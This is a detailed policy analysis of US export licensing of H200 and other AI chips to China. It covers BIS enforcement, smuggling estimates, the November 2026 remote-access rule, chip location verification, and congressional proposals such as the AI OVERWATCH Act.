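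BIS has approved licenses worth more than $23 billion for companies on Commerce's own blacklist, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *McCaul Shares Updated Data on Tech Transferred to Blacklisted Chinese Companies*.

Tencent, listed since January 2025, was the only one of these buyers on the Pentagon's list when BIS approved the sales. The Pentagon added Alibaba, Baidu and BYD on June 8, 2026, four weeks after the date of the license summary. It had withdrawn a February version of the list within minutes of publishing it, without explanation, according to Fortune (2026).

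But the Pentagon had reached its view much earlier. The House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party (2025) cites reports that Deputy Secretary Stephen Feinberg told Congress on October 7, 2025, that Alibaba, Baidu and BYD should be on the list. That was two months before Trump offered China the H200. The Pentagon can review export license applications, so it had a chance to object to these sales, but the public record doesn't show whether it did.

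Commerce says it followed the January rule. It also pointed to the applicants' own low ratings of the diversion risk, according to Attack of the Fanboy's *The Commerce Department approved sales of AI chips to Chinese military firms*, which draws on New York Times reporting. But those ratings cover only diversion, and Tencent could train a model useful to the PLA without diverting any chips.

The companies dispute the label. Tencent called its listing "a mistake" and has sought removal, and China's Foreign Ministry called the list discriminatory. The Next Web's *Pentagon adds Alibaba, Baidu, BYD, and Unitree to its Chinese military companies* points out that the Pentagon doesn't have to present public evidence for a listing. WilmerHale notes that the Pentagon has so far successfully defended its use of the law in court. But judges defer to the Pentagon when they review such decisions, so those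 victories don't establish how much any company does for the PLA.

Politicians tend to overlook these distinctions. At the December hearing that Hendrix transcribed, Senator Elizabeth Warren said Nvidia had "sold nearly a million advanced chips to China, including sales to Chinese military companies". If she meant the license records, a million is roughly the number of chips BIS approved, including AMD's. Nvidia's H200 sales were far smaller, and selling to a listed company isn't the same as selling to the PLA.

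### How many chips military tasks need

The procurement notices contain some of the few public figures on the PLA's computing needs, and they are small. The laboratory that wanted 16 H100s planned to use them with two language models, with 70 billion and 32 billion parameters. By the usual rule of thumb, adapting the larger model to a billion tokens of specialized text takes about 4.2 × 10²⁰ operations. Sixteen H100s running at a third of their rated speed could do that in 22 hours.

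Running a model takes about two operations per parameter per token, a third of what training takes. At the same efficiency, 1,000 H200s could process about 200 billion tokens a day with the 70-billion-parameter model, enough to read about 150 million 1,000-word reports.

The request for 10 million core hours is harder to convert. Spread over a year, it comes to about 1,140 cores running constantly. If these are ordinary processor cores, they would fit in a few dozen servers at most. If a core hour meant an hour on a whole A100, the request would need the equivalent of about 360 H100s.

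| Task | H100s or H200s |
| --- | --- |
| The PLA laboratory's request of May 2025 | 16 |
| 10 million A100 hours in a year | 360 |
| All 540 requests that WireScreen found, if each was for 16 H100s | 8,640 |
| Final training run of Kimi K2.5, in a month | 6,800 |
| Final training run of GPT-5, in a month | 77,000 |

The figure in the third row is only a guess about scale, since requests vary in size and many were for older chips. It equals 1% of the chips that BIS had approved by May 2026. Secret programs could need many times more, and demand will grow if the PLA starts running large models around the clock for intelligence work or cyberattacks. Still, the tasks in the published notices need tens, hundreds or perhaps thousands of chips.

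A cap on bulk sales therefore does little to prevent direct military use, and knowing who has the chips matters more than limiting the total. If the PLA needed 10,000 H200s, cutting licensed sales from 880,000 to 100,000 would still leave ten times what it needed. Even if the US refused every license, China would still have its smuggled chips, which equaled 660,000 H100s through 2025 by the median estimate Feith cited. The shortages Costello found suggest that general scarcity does inconvenience military buyers. But a government can probably give its armed forces priority, so civilian companies would bear most of any shortage.

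### Models the PLA adopts

The military case for refusing bulk sales has to depend mostly on civilian AI. McFaul and Bresnick argue that commercial companies, not the Chinese government, develop China's most capable models, and that slowing these companies would also slow the PLA. Huang's argument about reliability doesn't refute this, because a model trained on Nvidia's chips can run on Huawei's.

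The CSET notices show that the PLA wants such models. In March 2025, two months after DeepSeek released R1, a unit in Anhui Province sought a cyber training system that could work with "DeepSeek and other large models" and offer "intelligent attack" functions. In August, another unit sought a DeepSeek model for translation, document writing, flight path analysis and image comparison. The PLA also sought DeepSeek models to coordinate unmanned vehicles and to support propaganda and "psychological attack". The notices are requests for software and don't show whether the systems worked or reached operational units. McFaul and Bresnick describe the PLA as experimenting.

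How much licensed chips would help the PLA depends on how much they improve China's models. Full use of the approvals might bring Chinese developers one and a half to two months closer to the American frontier, and distillation might halve that gain. The PLA would then get models of a given ability that much sooner. The gain is smaller still where a freely available American model is nearly as good. The "DeepSeek-70B" that the PLA laboratory wanted in May 2025 was probably a version of Llama, a model published by the American company Meta, that DeepSeek had trained on R1's answers.

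Two months matter little for a drone command system when building it, testing it and training its operators take years. They could matter a good deal in cyberwarfare, where a unit can start using a new model the day it is released, while defenders need time to fix the vulnerabilities the model can find.

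## Whether license conditions can be enforced

Most of the January 2026 license conditions are promises about what will happen in China after the chips arrive. BIS can hold a buyer to them only if it can find out where the chips are and who is using them. It has a small enforcement staff, needs Beijing's permission to inspect sites in China, and otherwise depends on what chipmakers, exporters and data centers report.

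### Staff and budget

BIS's enforcement branch had 247 people, offices in 12 American cities and officers in nine places abroad, according to the Heritage Foundation's *The $122 Million That Can Protect America’s Technological Edge*. Most of the American offices have about 10 to 12 agents, a former BIS agent says in Export Compliance Daily's *Larger BIS Budget Would Mean More Outreach, Enforcement* (2025). These agents police all controlled exports, not just AI chips.

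BIS officers abroad matter most for chips that have already left the United States, because they visit the buyers. In June 2025 BIS had 12 of these officers worldwide and Under Secretary Kessler wanted 30, according to Axios' *BIS head defends budget hike request* (2025). Mondaq's *More Guards, No Guides* reports that the number later reached 25 and that BIS's 2027 budget request would raise it above 65. The request would also add 290 enforcement agents and 38 engineers, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS Looks to Significantly Expand Enforcement in FY 2027*.

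The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) asked for $450 million in total, nearly double its 2026 budget, which Torres Trade Law puts at $235 million. Congress may not approve that amount. The *BIS FY2026 Congressional Budget Submission* (2025) requested $303 million for 2026, and BIS received $68 million less.

The licensing staff has been shrinking, and Tom's Hardware's *US export control agency has lost nearly a fifth of its licensing* reports that applications were taking 76 days. The same office negotiates chip exports to the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia one by one, which leaves less time to review a Chinese cloud company's customer checks carefully.

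### Inspections in China

BIS checks on buyers mainly through end-use checks, in which an officer visits the site and looks for the goods. Beijing allowed none for more than two years. In October 2022, BIS changed its rules so that it could add a company to the Entity List if the company's government blocked a check. BIS enforcement chief Matthew Axelrod told senators that the agency had since completed more than 90 checks in China, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Enforcement of China Export Restrictions a Top Priority, Senate Hears*. His count appears to date from 2023, long before the first H200 license.

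This suggests that Beijing cooperates when refusing would hurt Chinese companies. The threat is probably weaker for H200s, because Beijing restricts their import and chips already installed keep working. BIS also added no companies to the list between October 2025 and November 23, 2026, according to The Korea Times' *US blacklists Megaspeed cloud company linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026).

An officer can learn a lot from a visit if allowed to choose which chips to inspect. Suppose a company licensed to receive 75,000 H200s has passed 5% of them, or 3,750 chips, to others. If an officer picks 60 serial numbers at random and asks to see those chips, the chance that at least one is missing is 1 − 0.95⁶⁰, or about 95%. Since BIS had approved only 21 applications by May 2026, even a few officers could visit every buyer, but getting access is harder. A visit also shows only where the chips are that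 day. To learn who has been using them, the officer would need the operator's records, which the operator could have edited.

### Smuggled chips

On December 8, 2025, the day Trump offered China the H200, the Justice Department unsealed a case about a network that had exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s. One company and its owner had already pleaded guilty. A commentary from the Daily Caller News Foundation describes a network that used straw purchasers, who buy on someone else's behalf, and removed the labels from Nvidia's chips.

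At $27,000 each, $160 million buys about 5,900 chips, less than 1% of the 660,000 H100-equivalents in the smuggling estimate David Feith gave the Senate. Prosecutions therefore show how smugglers work, but they don't measure how many chips are smuggled.

Analysts can estimate the total number of chips smuggled into China in two ways. They can compare the chips sold to another country with the data centers known to be there. Some of the leftover chips may have gone to China, but others may be in data centers that nobody has publicized. Analysts can also count sellers in Chinese markets and guess how much each one sells, but this misses chips that go straight from a shell company to a large buyer. Both methods rely on a few well-documented deals, and the analyst has to guess how many similar deals went unnoticed.

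The results vary accordingly:

| Estimate | Period | Middle figure | Range |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CNAS | 2024 | 140,000 chips | 10,000 to several hundred thousand |
| Cited by Feith | through 2025 | 660,000 H100-equivalents | 290,000 to 1.6 million |
| ChinaTalk | stock in spring 2026 | 452,000 H100-equivalents | 193,500 to 1.3 million |

The CNAS figure counts chips of any speed, while the other two are in H100 equivalents. Even the low ends of the two later ranges exceed the 90,000 to 130,000 H200s that Nvidia had probably sold to China under license by late October 2026.

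Smuggling can stay profitable even when many shipments are seized. Traders in Shenzhen were asking at least $3 million for a B300 server. A smuggler who bought five in the United States for about $550,000 each and had four seized could still recover the full $2.75 million by selling the fifth. Seizures alone are therefore a weak deterrent, so much depends on prison terms, fines and blacklisting. In *FY27 BIS Budget* (Kessler 2026), the under secretary called the penalties under earlier administrations "anemic" and promised Congress stronger enforcement.

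### Megaspeed

The Megaspeed case shows how slowly BIS can act against a large suspect. The Commerce Department began investigating the Singapore cloud company in 2024. In May 2025, investigators asked Nvidia for records of its direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed, and a month later Nvidia put the company on its internal "no sell" list, according to a joint Commerce and Justice statement summarized in Qazinform's *U.S. blacklists Nvidia-linked Megaspeed* (2026). The Justice Department is leading a criminal investigation.

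BIS put Megaspeed on the Entity List on November 23, 2026, 17 months after Nvidia stopped selling to it. It also listed six linked companies in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand. BIS cited a "significant risk" that they would divert advanced chips, according to Gulf News' *Megaspeed hit with US trade ban*. This standard is much lower than the one for a criminal conviction, so a listing should be one of BIS's quicker tools. Megaspeed says it obeys US export law, and no court has found otherwise.

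The listing came after a scandal over Jensen Huang's relationship with a former Megaspeed executive put the company in the news. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had complained publicly that the Commerce Department hadn't acted. He also asked whether Nvidia knew its client and had made a "robust effort" to prevent leaks, The Korea Times reports. Democratic lawmakers are investigating whether Nvidia influenced the inquiry. The delay may have an innocent explanation, since a listing can alert suspects in a criminal case, but neither department has offered one publicly.

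Chris McGuire criticized Megaspeed's listing because it lacks "Footnote 4", a label that extends an Entity List ban to foreign-made goods that depend on American technology. Nvidia's chips come from Taiwan, so he thought the listing would have almost no effect on Megaspeed's purchases. BIS replied that exporting any advanced AI chip to Megaspeed is now unlawful, wherever the chip was made. Tom's Hardware's *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips* supports BIS, because a separate worldwide rule already covers foreign-made advanced chips. McGuire's objection still applies to weaker chips that the rule doesn't cover.

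### The November 2026 rule on remote access

Until November 2026, Chinese companies could rent chips abroad that they couldn't buy. According to an article in the National Law Review (2026), Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand were among the largest importers of advanced AI chips by the mid-2020s, partly because data centers there served Chinese customers.

BIS published an interim final rule against this practice on November 16, 2026, and it took effect three days later. BIS has to enforce the rule, but described it as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury Department and the National Security Council. A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations said he had never seen a BIS rule that BIS had not written (Stan, 2026, *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*).

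Exporters need a license for chips bound for a foreign data center if they know that the data center gives, or will give, companies from China, Macau and other D:5 countries access to more than 12 million TPP. An H200 has a TPP of 15,832, so 758 H200s exceed the threshold, as do 334 B200s.

That is a small amount for a frontier developer. Training DeepSeek's V3 took 2.8 million chip-hours on H800s, which are as fast at arithmetic as H200s, so the same run would take about five months on 758 H200s. Training GPT-5 on the same chips would take more than eight years, by Epoch AI's speculative estimate. The 36,000 B200s that ByteDance reportedly used in Malaysia come to 108 times the threshold.

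A provider can't avoid the rule by dividing a Chinese customer's chips among several buildings, because the threshold applies jointly to all data centers that share resources, balance workloads and replicate data "as a unified whole", including over digital links. But if ten unrelated providers each rented 700 H200s to the same Chinese company, they would apparently all stay below the threshold. The company would have 7,000 chips, poorly connected for one large training run but suitable for small experiments, which use most of an AI company's compute.

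The rule also covers a customer from outside China that trains models for a Chinese company or supplies models to it, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026). This makes it harder to use a front company if the data center can find out who its customer works for.

**Presumed knowledge.** A company that wants to sell servers to a data center in Japan has to ask how the data center screens its customers, including whether any of them have Chinese owners. If the data center refuses to answer or can't, BIS presumes that the seller knows of a prohibited use unless the seller resolves the doubt before shipping. Sellers therefore can't protect themselves by not asking. This is a sensible way for a small agency to get information, because Nvidia's distributors do the questioning, but a data center that lies convincingly can still fool them.

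The duty continues after the sale. If the Japanese data center later takes on enough Chinese customers to cross the threshold, BIS treats the change as a new transfer of the chips. The operator then needs a license, even if it never dealt with the exporter.

Sending the chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil now requires a license whatever their use, because BIS sees a high risk of diversion there. Companies with American headquarters or parents are exempt, but their suppliers must report each month which chips they sent, how many, and to whom, as another article in the National Law Review (2026) explains. BIS can compare those reports with what it finds at the site. Malaysia's trade minister has said that data centers there will have to disclose their chip imports and electricity use, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad*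 (2026). Those disclosures would also help, because a data center that had imported 36,000 B200s should draw well over 36 megawatts when busy, and a much lower reading would be a reason to visit.

Data centers that already serve Chinese customers above the threshold have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get a license or "face future export restrictions". WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the rule doesn't identify the prohibition that such a license would lift. An existing service involves no new shipment or change of use, so BIS's surest penalty may be to deny the operator future chips.

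The license requirement doesn't apply to computing used only for recommender systems, which rank, filter or suggest products and content on sites such as online shops and social media. The exporter must report the arrangement to BIS, and systems that generate new content don't qualify. Katten points out that the rule's preamble seems to contradict this exemption, since it gives operators serving recommender systems 90 days before they need a license. The exemption is also hard to enforce because the same chips could be used at other times to train a language model.

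The rule does not cover data centers in the United States. Chips installed there have not been exported, so a Chinese company can apparently still rent them without a license.

### Was renting already illegal?

BIS says its October 2023 rule already covered some rentals. That rule required a license for chips going to a third country if they were "for an entity" headquartered in China. BIS now reads this to cover chips for a data center where a Chinese company remotely uses more than half of the computing power. It encourages companies that broke the rule under this reading to report themselves.

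BIS had previously said nearly the opposite. WilmerHale quotes widely cited BIS advice that providing computing capacity "would not be subject to the EAR", because the provider ships nothing to the user. In January 2026, the House voted 369 to 22 for a bill to let BIS regulate remote access. BIS still did not treat cloud services as exports at that time, according to *House Passes Remote Access Security Act to Limit Adversaries' Remote Access* (Wise, 2026). BIS supported the bill, which suggests it did not already have that power.

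Guidance from mid-2026 also fits poorly with the new reading. NTD's *US Takes Step to Halt Nvidia AI Chip Shipments to Chinese Firms* reports that the Commerce Department said it would enforce license requirements for chips sent to Chinese-owned companies abroad, but didn't require data centers to stop using chips they already had.

BIS's best defense is that it distinguishes between selling a service and exporting chips for someone. A general cloud company with some Chinese customers is selling a service, but when a company imports 36,000 chips to serve one Chinese developer, the chips are arguably exported for that developer. This is a reasonable reading of "for an entity", but Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) calls BIS's claims about past deployments "contestable", and companies that followed the earlier advice would have a strong argument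 in court. Challengers to the new controls could make a similar argument, because the bill that would have settled BIS's authority hasn't become law.

### Restricting rental while licensing sales

Critics see a contradiction between limiting what Chinese companies can rent and licensing sales to them. When Congress was considering limits on rental in early 2026, just after the H200 rule, the Institute for Security and Technology wrote that the two developments "sent mixed signals" about what Washington wanted. The November rule sharpened the contrast, because a data center in Malaysia now needs a license to rent 758 H200s to ByteDance, while BIS approved the sale of 75,000 to the company in China.

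The usual reply is that rental let Chinese companies use, in any quantity and without a license, chips that BIS would never have let them buy, including Blackwells. BIS says the new rule ensures that its existing restrictions "cannot be circumvented" this way. BIS reviews rental applications case by case, as it does for H200 sales, so rental isn't banned.

This reply explains why B200s count toward the threshold, but not why H200s count in the same way when BIS is willing to ship them to Shanghai. If the worry is losing track of the chips, rented ones in Singapore are also less risky than those shipped to China, since they are easier to inspect and to cut off. A more consistent rule would set a higher threshold for chips that qualify for sale to China. Alternatively, BIS can review applications for H200 rentals more generously without changing the rule's text.

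### Locating a chip by its reply time

Several members of Congress want a way to verify where chips are. The usual method relies on a secret key inside the chip. A trusted server sends the chip a random number, the chip signs it with the key and sends it back, and the server measures how long this took. Light travels through optical fiber at about 200 kilometers per millisecond, so each millisecond of the round trip corresponds to at most 100 kilometers. If a server in Singapore gets an answer within 5 milliseconds, the chip is at most 500 kilometers away. Shenzhen is about 2,600 kilometers from Singapore, so an answer from there would take at least 26 milliseconds over fiber, or about 17 milliseconds over a radio link, which is faster.

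A chip's owner can delay its reply to the server but can't make the signal travel faster. The chip can therefore seem farther away than it is, but not closer, unless someone extracts its key and puts a copy in a device near the server.

A slow response proves much less than a fast one, because the delay may come from network congestion or an indirect cable route. A chip that doesn't respond at all may be in Shenzhen, but it may also be broken, switched off or disconnected for security reasons. Investigators would learn the most if many chips from one shipment stopped responding at the same time.

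Checking a chip's location by its response time suits chips that are supposed to be in Singapore or Malaysia. It does little for an H200 licensed to a company in Shanghai, where the concern is that the chip might be moved to another building or used for another customer. A server in Seoul or Taipei, roughly 700 to 900 kilometers from Shanghai, could only place the chip within a circle that includes much of eastern China. A server in Shanghai could be more precise but would need Beijing's consent, and even that server could not distinguish neighboring buildings. Response times also do not show who is using a chip, since a B200 in Singapore responds just as quickly when a Chinese customer has rented it.

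Chipmakers oppose making such technology compulsory. The Semiconductor Industry Association's *SIA Statement on Chip Security Act* (2026) objects to mandates for "new, untested, and potentially infeasible on-chip mechanisms". The timing method needs less new hardware than this suggests, because recent Nvidia chips can already prove their identity with a built-in key. However, nobody has shown that the method works at scale against determined smugglers.

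Fleet Intelligence, the monitoring software that Huang promised senators, is one possible way to enforce license conditions. In December 2025, Nvidia described software of this kind as optional for customers. It reports the chips' power use, workload and faults. Reuters reported that Nvidia was also developing a location check based on reply times, to be offered first on Blackwell chips. Unlike a single location check, continuous reports can show thousands of chips running at full power for weeks, which suggests a large training run, although the software doesn't identify who is running it.

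An honest operator could use this software to find stolen chips or to reassure BIS, but a smuggler won't install it, so if it's optional it mainly protects chips that were at little risk. It isn't clear whether Huang meant to make it compulsory. BIS could require it for licensed H200s, if it runs on them, but Chinese regulators already suspected Nvidia of building backdoors into the H20 and might forbid it.

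### What BIS can check

The January conditions differ a great deal in how much BIS can verify:

| Condition | What BIS can check | What it has to take on trust |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chip specifications | Laboratory results from the United States | Very little |
| Cap of half the US sales | Sales and customs records | Very little, once BIS decides how to count |
| No delays for American customers | Orders and delivery dates | What the foundry would otherwise have made |
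| Chips stay with the buyer | Serial numbers during a visit | Everything between visits |
| Screening of remote users | Written procedures and customer names | Whether the buyer follows the procedures |
| No military use | Buyers and users on US lists | Who is behind an unlisted customer, and what it computes |
| No undisclosed transfer of model weights | Models published online | Private transfers |

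BIS can check the conditions that apply before export fairly well, because the records and laboratories are in the United States and the exporters have assets there to lose. Most of the conditions that apply afterward depend on the Chinese buyer, which does the "rigorous" customer screening that the Federal Register text requires. The exporter also has to vouch for remote users, as Morgan Lewis explains, but Nvidia can't see into a Chinese data center any better than BIS can. The limit on transferring model weights is the hardest to enforce, because a model with a trillion parameters takes up one or two terabytes, which fits on a portable drive.

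BIS has the most influence before all the chips have shipped. It could license 75,000 H200s but release them in lots of 10,000, with each new lot released only after an officer had confirmed that a random sample of the previous one was where it should be. A buyer waiting for its next lot would have a reason to allow the inspection, and if Beijing blocked the visit, only one lot would be at risk. These checks wouldn't reveal who was using the chips, so to detect military use BIS would still depend mostly on tips, intelligence and the buyer's own statements.

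## Who should decide on chip sales to China

Within a year, the Trump administration stopped H20 sales to China, allowed them again and opened the way for H200 sales, all without a vote in Congress. It had that power under ECRA, the same law that let the Biden administration impose the controls in 2022. *Congress Enters the Chip Wars* (Khawam, 2026) describes a long bipartisan consensus for restricting China's access that the Trump administration has upended. Congress is now close to writing limits into law. The dispute is partly over how dangerous the chips are and partly over whether a president may trade them for concessions from Beijing.

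### The case for presidential discretion

A president negotiating with Xi has to be able to make an offer quickly and withdraw it if China doesn't deliver. Congress usually changes export law through the annual defense bill. China can apply pressure much faster, because a shortage of its rare-earth magnets can stop an American assembly line within weeks. Lutnick openly linked the renewed H20 sales to a deal on magnets.

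The two countries made a clearer trade in the autumn of 2025. BIS had extended its Entity List restrictions to companies at least half owned by listed ones, and Beijing announced sweeping new controls on rare earths. After Trump and Xi met in South Korea at the end of October, both governments suspended these measures for a year. Trump could hardly have made that deal if he had needed a new law to suspend the American rule.

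Discretion also lets the government correct its mistakes. The usual cautionary example is a 1998 law that moved commercial satellites onto the munitions list after American companies were accused of helping China improve its rockets. American satellite makers then lost business to European competitors, some of which advertised satellites free of American parts. How much of that loss the law caused is disputed, but Congress took 14 years to let the president relax the rule. In *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA*, Tiahrt (2026), a former Republican congressman, wants Congress to leave the chip provisions out of this year's defense bill, the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), so that it doesn't harm the American AI chip industry.

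The H200 probably gives the United States little leverage, though. Beijing has kept most of the approved chips out of the mainland, so it is unlikely to give up much for permission to buy more. It has shown more interest in high-bandwidth memory and might offer more in return for Blackwell chips, but those concessions would help China's AI industry most.

### When a security control has a price

One argument against using export controls as a bargaining chip is that it weakens the security rationale for them. The United States asks the Netherlands and Japan to give up sales of chipmaking machines to China on the grounds that China's access to them is a security risk. If it then relaxes its own controls in return for magnets, Dutch and Japanese officials can reasonably conclude that the risk was smaller than they were told, or that their companies are losing sales so that the United States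 can win trade concessions.

If Beijing restricts rare earths and Washington relaxes a chip control in response, Beijing has a reason to restrict them again the next time it wants something. A firm rule against such trades, like the Biden administration's, would remove that incentive.

This argument doesn't rule out every bargain. Governments trade away weapons in arms control treaties, and a restriction that Washington would never lift gives Beijing no reason to change its behavior. Lifting a chip control in return for verified limits on military AI would serve the control's own purpose, unlike lifting it in return for magnets or soybeans. If the H200 does little harm, as the January rule implies, Washington loses little by trading it, but then the administration can't easily claim that the chip is a valuable concession.

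When one office makes the decision, companies also know whom to lobby. Representative Gregory Meeks pointed out that Nvidia's reported $25 million gift toward the White House ballroom came months before the H200 approval, according to The Business Times. The timing doesn't show that the gift influenced the decision. Moving the decision to Congress wouldn't end the lobbying, since Nvidia's greatest lobbying success of 2025 was getting Congress to drop a bill.

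### Whether Washington may charge for the chips

The government's share of the proceeds raises a separate legal problem. ECRA bars the government from charging a fee in connection with a license application. The administration could have argued that the 15% share of H20 revenue was a voluntary payment by companies that already had their licenses. But if officials expect the payment from every licensee, it is hard to distinguish from a license fee.

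The Constitution is the greater obstacle, because Congress can repeal ECRA's ban on fees but can't waive the clause forbidding any tax or duty on "Articles exported from any State." In *United States v. U.S. Shoe* (1998), the Supreme Court unanimously held that this clause barred a harbor charge of 0.125% of the value of exported cargo. The government had called the charge a fee for using the ports, but the Court held that a fee must match the service the exporter receives, and that a charge based on the cargo's value does not. By that test, a 15% share of revenue would almost certainly be a tax.

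The administration argues that its 25% charge on the H200 is a tariff on imports, which the Constitution allows. The Supreme Court's decision in *Federal Energy Administration v. Algonquin* (1976) helps its case, because it let the president use Section 232, the law behind the chip tariff, to charge fees on imported oil. The importer also owes the duty when the chips arrive in the United States, even if they never go on to China.

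A challenger would reply that the tariff is in effect an export tax. It falls mainly on chips that enter the country only to be tested and sent on to China, and importers can't reclaim it. In *Fairbank v. United States* (1901), the Court struck down a tax on export shipping documents because it amounted to a tax on the exports themselves. A court applying the same reasoning might well rule against the government, but *Algonquin* makes the outcome hard to predict.

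No court is known to have ruled on either arrangement as of early December 2026. The companies that pay are the obvious plaintiffs, but they need BIS's goodwill for their next license. Nvidia has less to lose by suing now that it has stopped shipping H200s. If it paid the full 25% on the $2.4 billion of H200s it sold to China in the October quarter, a refund would be about $600 million.

### The GAIN AI Act

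In 2025, Congress came close to limiting the president's discretion. Senator Jim Banks's GAIN AI Act, which would have put American buyers ahead of Chinese ones, was part of the defense bill the Senate passed 77 to 20 that October, according to Washington Technology's *AI export control bill passes Senate as NDAA amendment* (2025). The House's bill did not include it. Microsoft, which buys large numbers of AI chips, supported the act, while Nvidia and the Semiconductor Industry Association opposed it, as Nextgov's *Bill prioritizing American customers for AI chips not expected to make it* (2025) reports. Negotiators left it out of the final text, according to MeriTalk's *NDAA Drops AI Moratorium, TMF Renewal, but Packs Major Cyber Provisions*. They released that text on December 7, and Trump announced the H200 decision the next day.

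The act went further than its "America first" description suggests. The version printed in the Congressional Record (2025) declared that it should be US policy to deny export licenses for the most powerful AI chips, including all those with a TPP of 4,800 or more. The H200's TPP is more than three times that. For weaker chips, the policy was to restrict exports to countries of concern while American buyers were waiting for the same chips.

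In *Banks Secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026), the Office of Senator Jim Banks claims that the January rule incorporated the act's core principles. The rule did incorporate the priority for American customers, through its supply certifications, but it did the opposite of what the act recommended for chips like the H200.

### From arms sales to the AI OVERWATCH Act

Brian Mast's AI OVERWATCH Act takes its procedure from the law on arms sales, which requires the president to notify Congress of a large sale in advance and lets Congress block it by joint resolution. According to Tom's Hardware's *Congress wants veto power over Trump administration for AI chip exports*, Mast's first version would have given Congress 30 days to review each license, ended existing licenses, and blocked new ones until the administration submitted a strategy. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved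 the bill 42 to 2 in January 2026, according to Kasanmascheff's *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China*.

The review gives Congress less power than a veto, though supporters and opponents both describe it as one. A joint resolution needs the president's signature, and a president whose officials want to grant a license will presumably refuse to sign. Congress would then need a two-thirds vote in both chambers to override him. The new Congress will have at least 259 Democrats in the House and 56 in the Senate, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). If everyone voted, they would need up to 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate. Congress has never blocked an arms sale this way. In 2019, it passed three resolutions against sales to Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, and Trump vetoed them all.

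The notice could still change decisions. Before each license took effect, BIS would have to send the committees the application and its reasons for approving it. Under current law, Mast could not publish the H200 records until months after BIS had approved the sales.

In April 2026, Banks and Elizabeth Warren introduced a Senate version with two more senators from each party (Senate Banking Committee, *Banks, Warren Introduce AI OVERWATCH Act*, 2026). It combined the 30-day notice with an outright ban on exporting the most capable chips to adversaries, according to a summary by FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group that supports the bill. Two months later, Mast offered the text as an amendment to the House defense bill.

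### What the June text would do

Mast's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (House Rules Committee, 2026) bans "restricted" data-center chips and allows licenses for other "covered" ones. A chip is restricted if its total processing performance (TPP) is at least 21,000, or if its TPP is at least 1,600 and its performance density is at least 21. The B200 is banned because its TPP is 36,000. The H200 has a TPP of 15,800 and a density of about 19, so it falls just outside the ban.

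Chips that first went on sale after January 1, 2026 face a much lower TPP limit of 4,800, or less if their density is high enough. Nvidia could not get around the ban by selling half a B200. It could still design another chip like the H20 and apply for a license, because the H20's speed and density are low enough to meet even the limits for new chips.

The rules apply to any buyer located in China, including Hong Kong and Macau, and to companies elsewhere that are headquartered in China or have a Chinese ultimate parent. A foreign company's operation in China, such as Tesla's in Shanghai, would need a license too.

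Before approving a covered chip, BIS would have to certify to Congress, among other things, that the buyer has not supported, does not support and will not support China's military, intelligence, surveillance or cyber capabilities, directly or indirectly. The government must also have no information to the contrary. BIS could hardly certify this for Tencent, Alibaba, Baidu or BYD while the Pentagon lists them as Chinese military companies.

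Another certification is that the license will not harm the American lead in total installed processing power. Taken literally, this rules out every sale, since each H200 sent to China adds to China's total and not to America's. A looser reading would rule out very few. Suppose the United States has ten times as much compute as China, and China has the equivalent of 1.8 million H100s. A license for 75,000 H200s would reduce the ratio to about 9.6. BIS could call that reduction harmless, and could reach the same conclusion for each of the next ten licenses.

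### What would happen to H200 licenses

The June text would end every existing license to export H200s or MI325Xs to a buyer in China on the day the bill became law. That would cancel the unused part of all 21 approvals in the released records. Nvidia has already halted its shipments, so the immediate effect would be greater for AMD. The text doesn't require anyone to return chips already delivered.

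BIS would then have to reject every new application within one business day. This requirement would last until 14 days after the Commerce Department sent Congress an "American Artificial Intelligence Victory Strategy," which must assess, among other things, whether China would slow its own chipmaking if it could buy American chips. After that, BIS could grant licenses again with the certifications and 30 days' notice, or 60 days for notices sent between July 10 and September 7. So a company could get a new H200 license no earlier than 44 days after Congress received the strategy.

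The bill is meant to limit executive discretion, but it leaves a good deal by setting no deadline for the strategy. An administration that wanted to sell chips could submit a short strategy within weeks, while one that opposed sales could block them for years by never finishing it.

The Senate's July version may restrict H200 sales less. According to Banks's office, the Commerce Department would certify that sales of less advanced chips don't reduce American supply, break existing limits on users or give unauthorized parties remote access. These conditions resemble those in the January rule. The office's summary doesn't mention ending existing licenses.

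| Version | Blackwell-class chips | Existing H200 licenses | New H200 licenses |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First House bill | Congress could block sales | Ended | Blocked until the strategy, then 30-day review |
| Senate bill, April 2026 | Banned | Not in FDD Action's summary | Certifications and 30-day notice |
| Mast's text, June 2026 | Banned, no end date | Ended | Blocked until 14 days after the strategy, then certifications and 30-day notice |
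| Senate defense bill, July 2026 | Banned for 18 months | Not in Banks's summary | Certifications |

The negotiators had not released the final text by December 3, so the public could not yet tell whether existing H200 licenses would survive.

### Whether the ban on Blackwell chips would end

Accounts of the ban's length seem to conflict. A July news item, which Senator Jim Banks's office reposted as *Tech* (2026), reports that the Senate shortened the ban from two years to 18 months. Lau and colleagues write that the version circulating in November would ban sales permanently. In early December, Bloomberg's Eastland described the ban as lasting "at least 18 months."

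In the June text, the ban has no end date. But starting 24 months after the strategy reaches Congress, the head of BIS may change the thresholds that define a restricted chip. Each change would require approval from a majority of an interagency committee, 30 days' consultation with Congress and a finding that it doesn't harm national security. BIS could therefore release the B200 from the ban without a new law.

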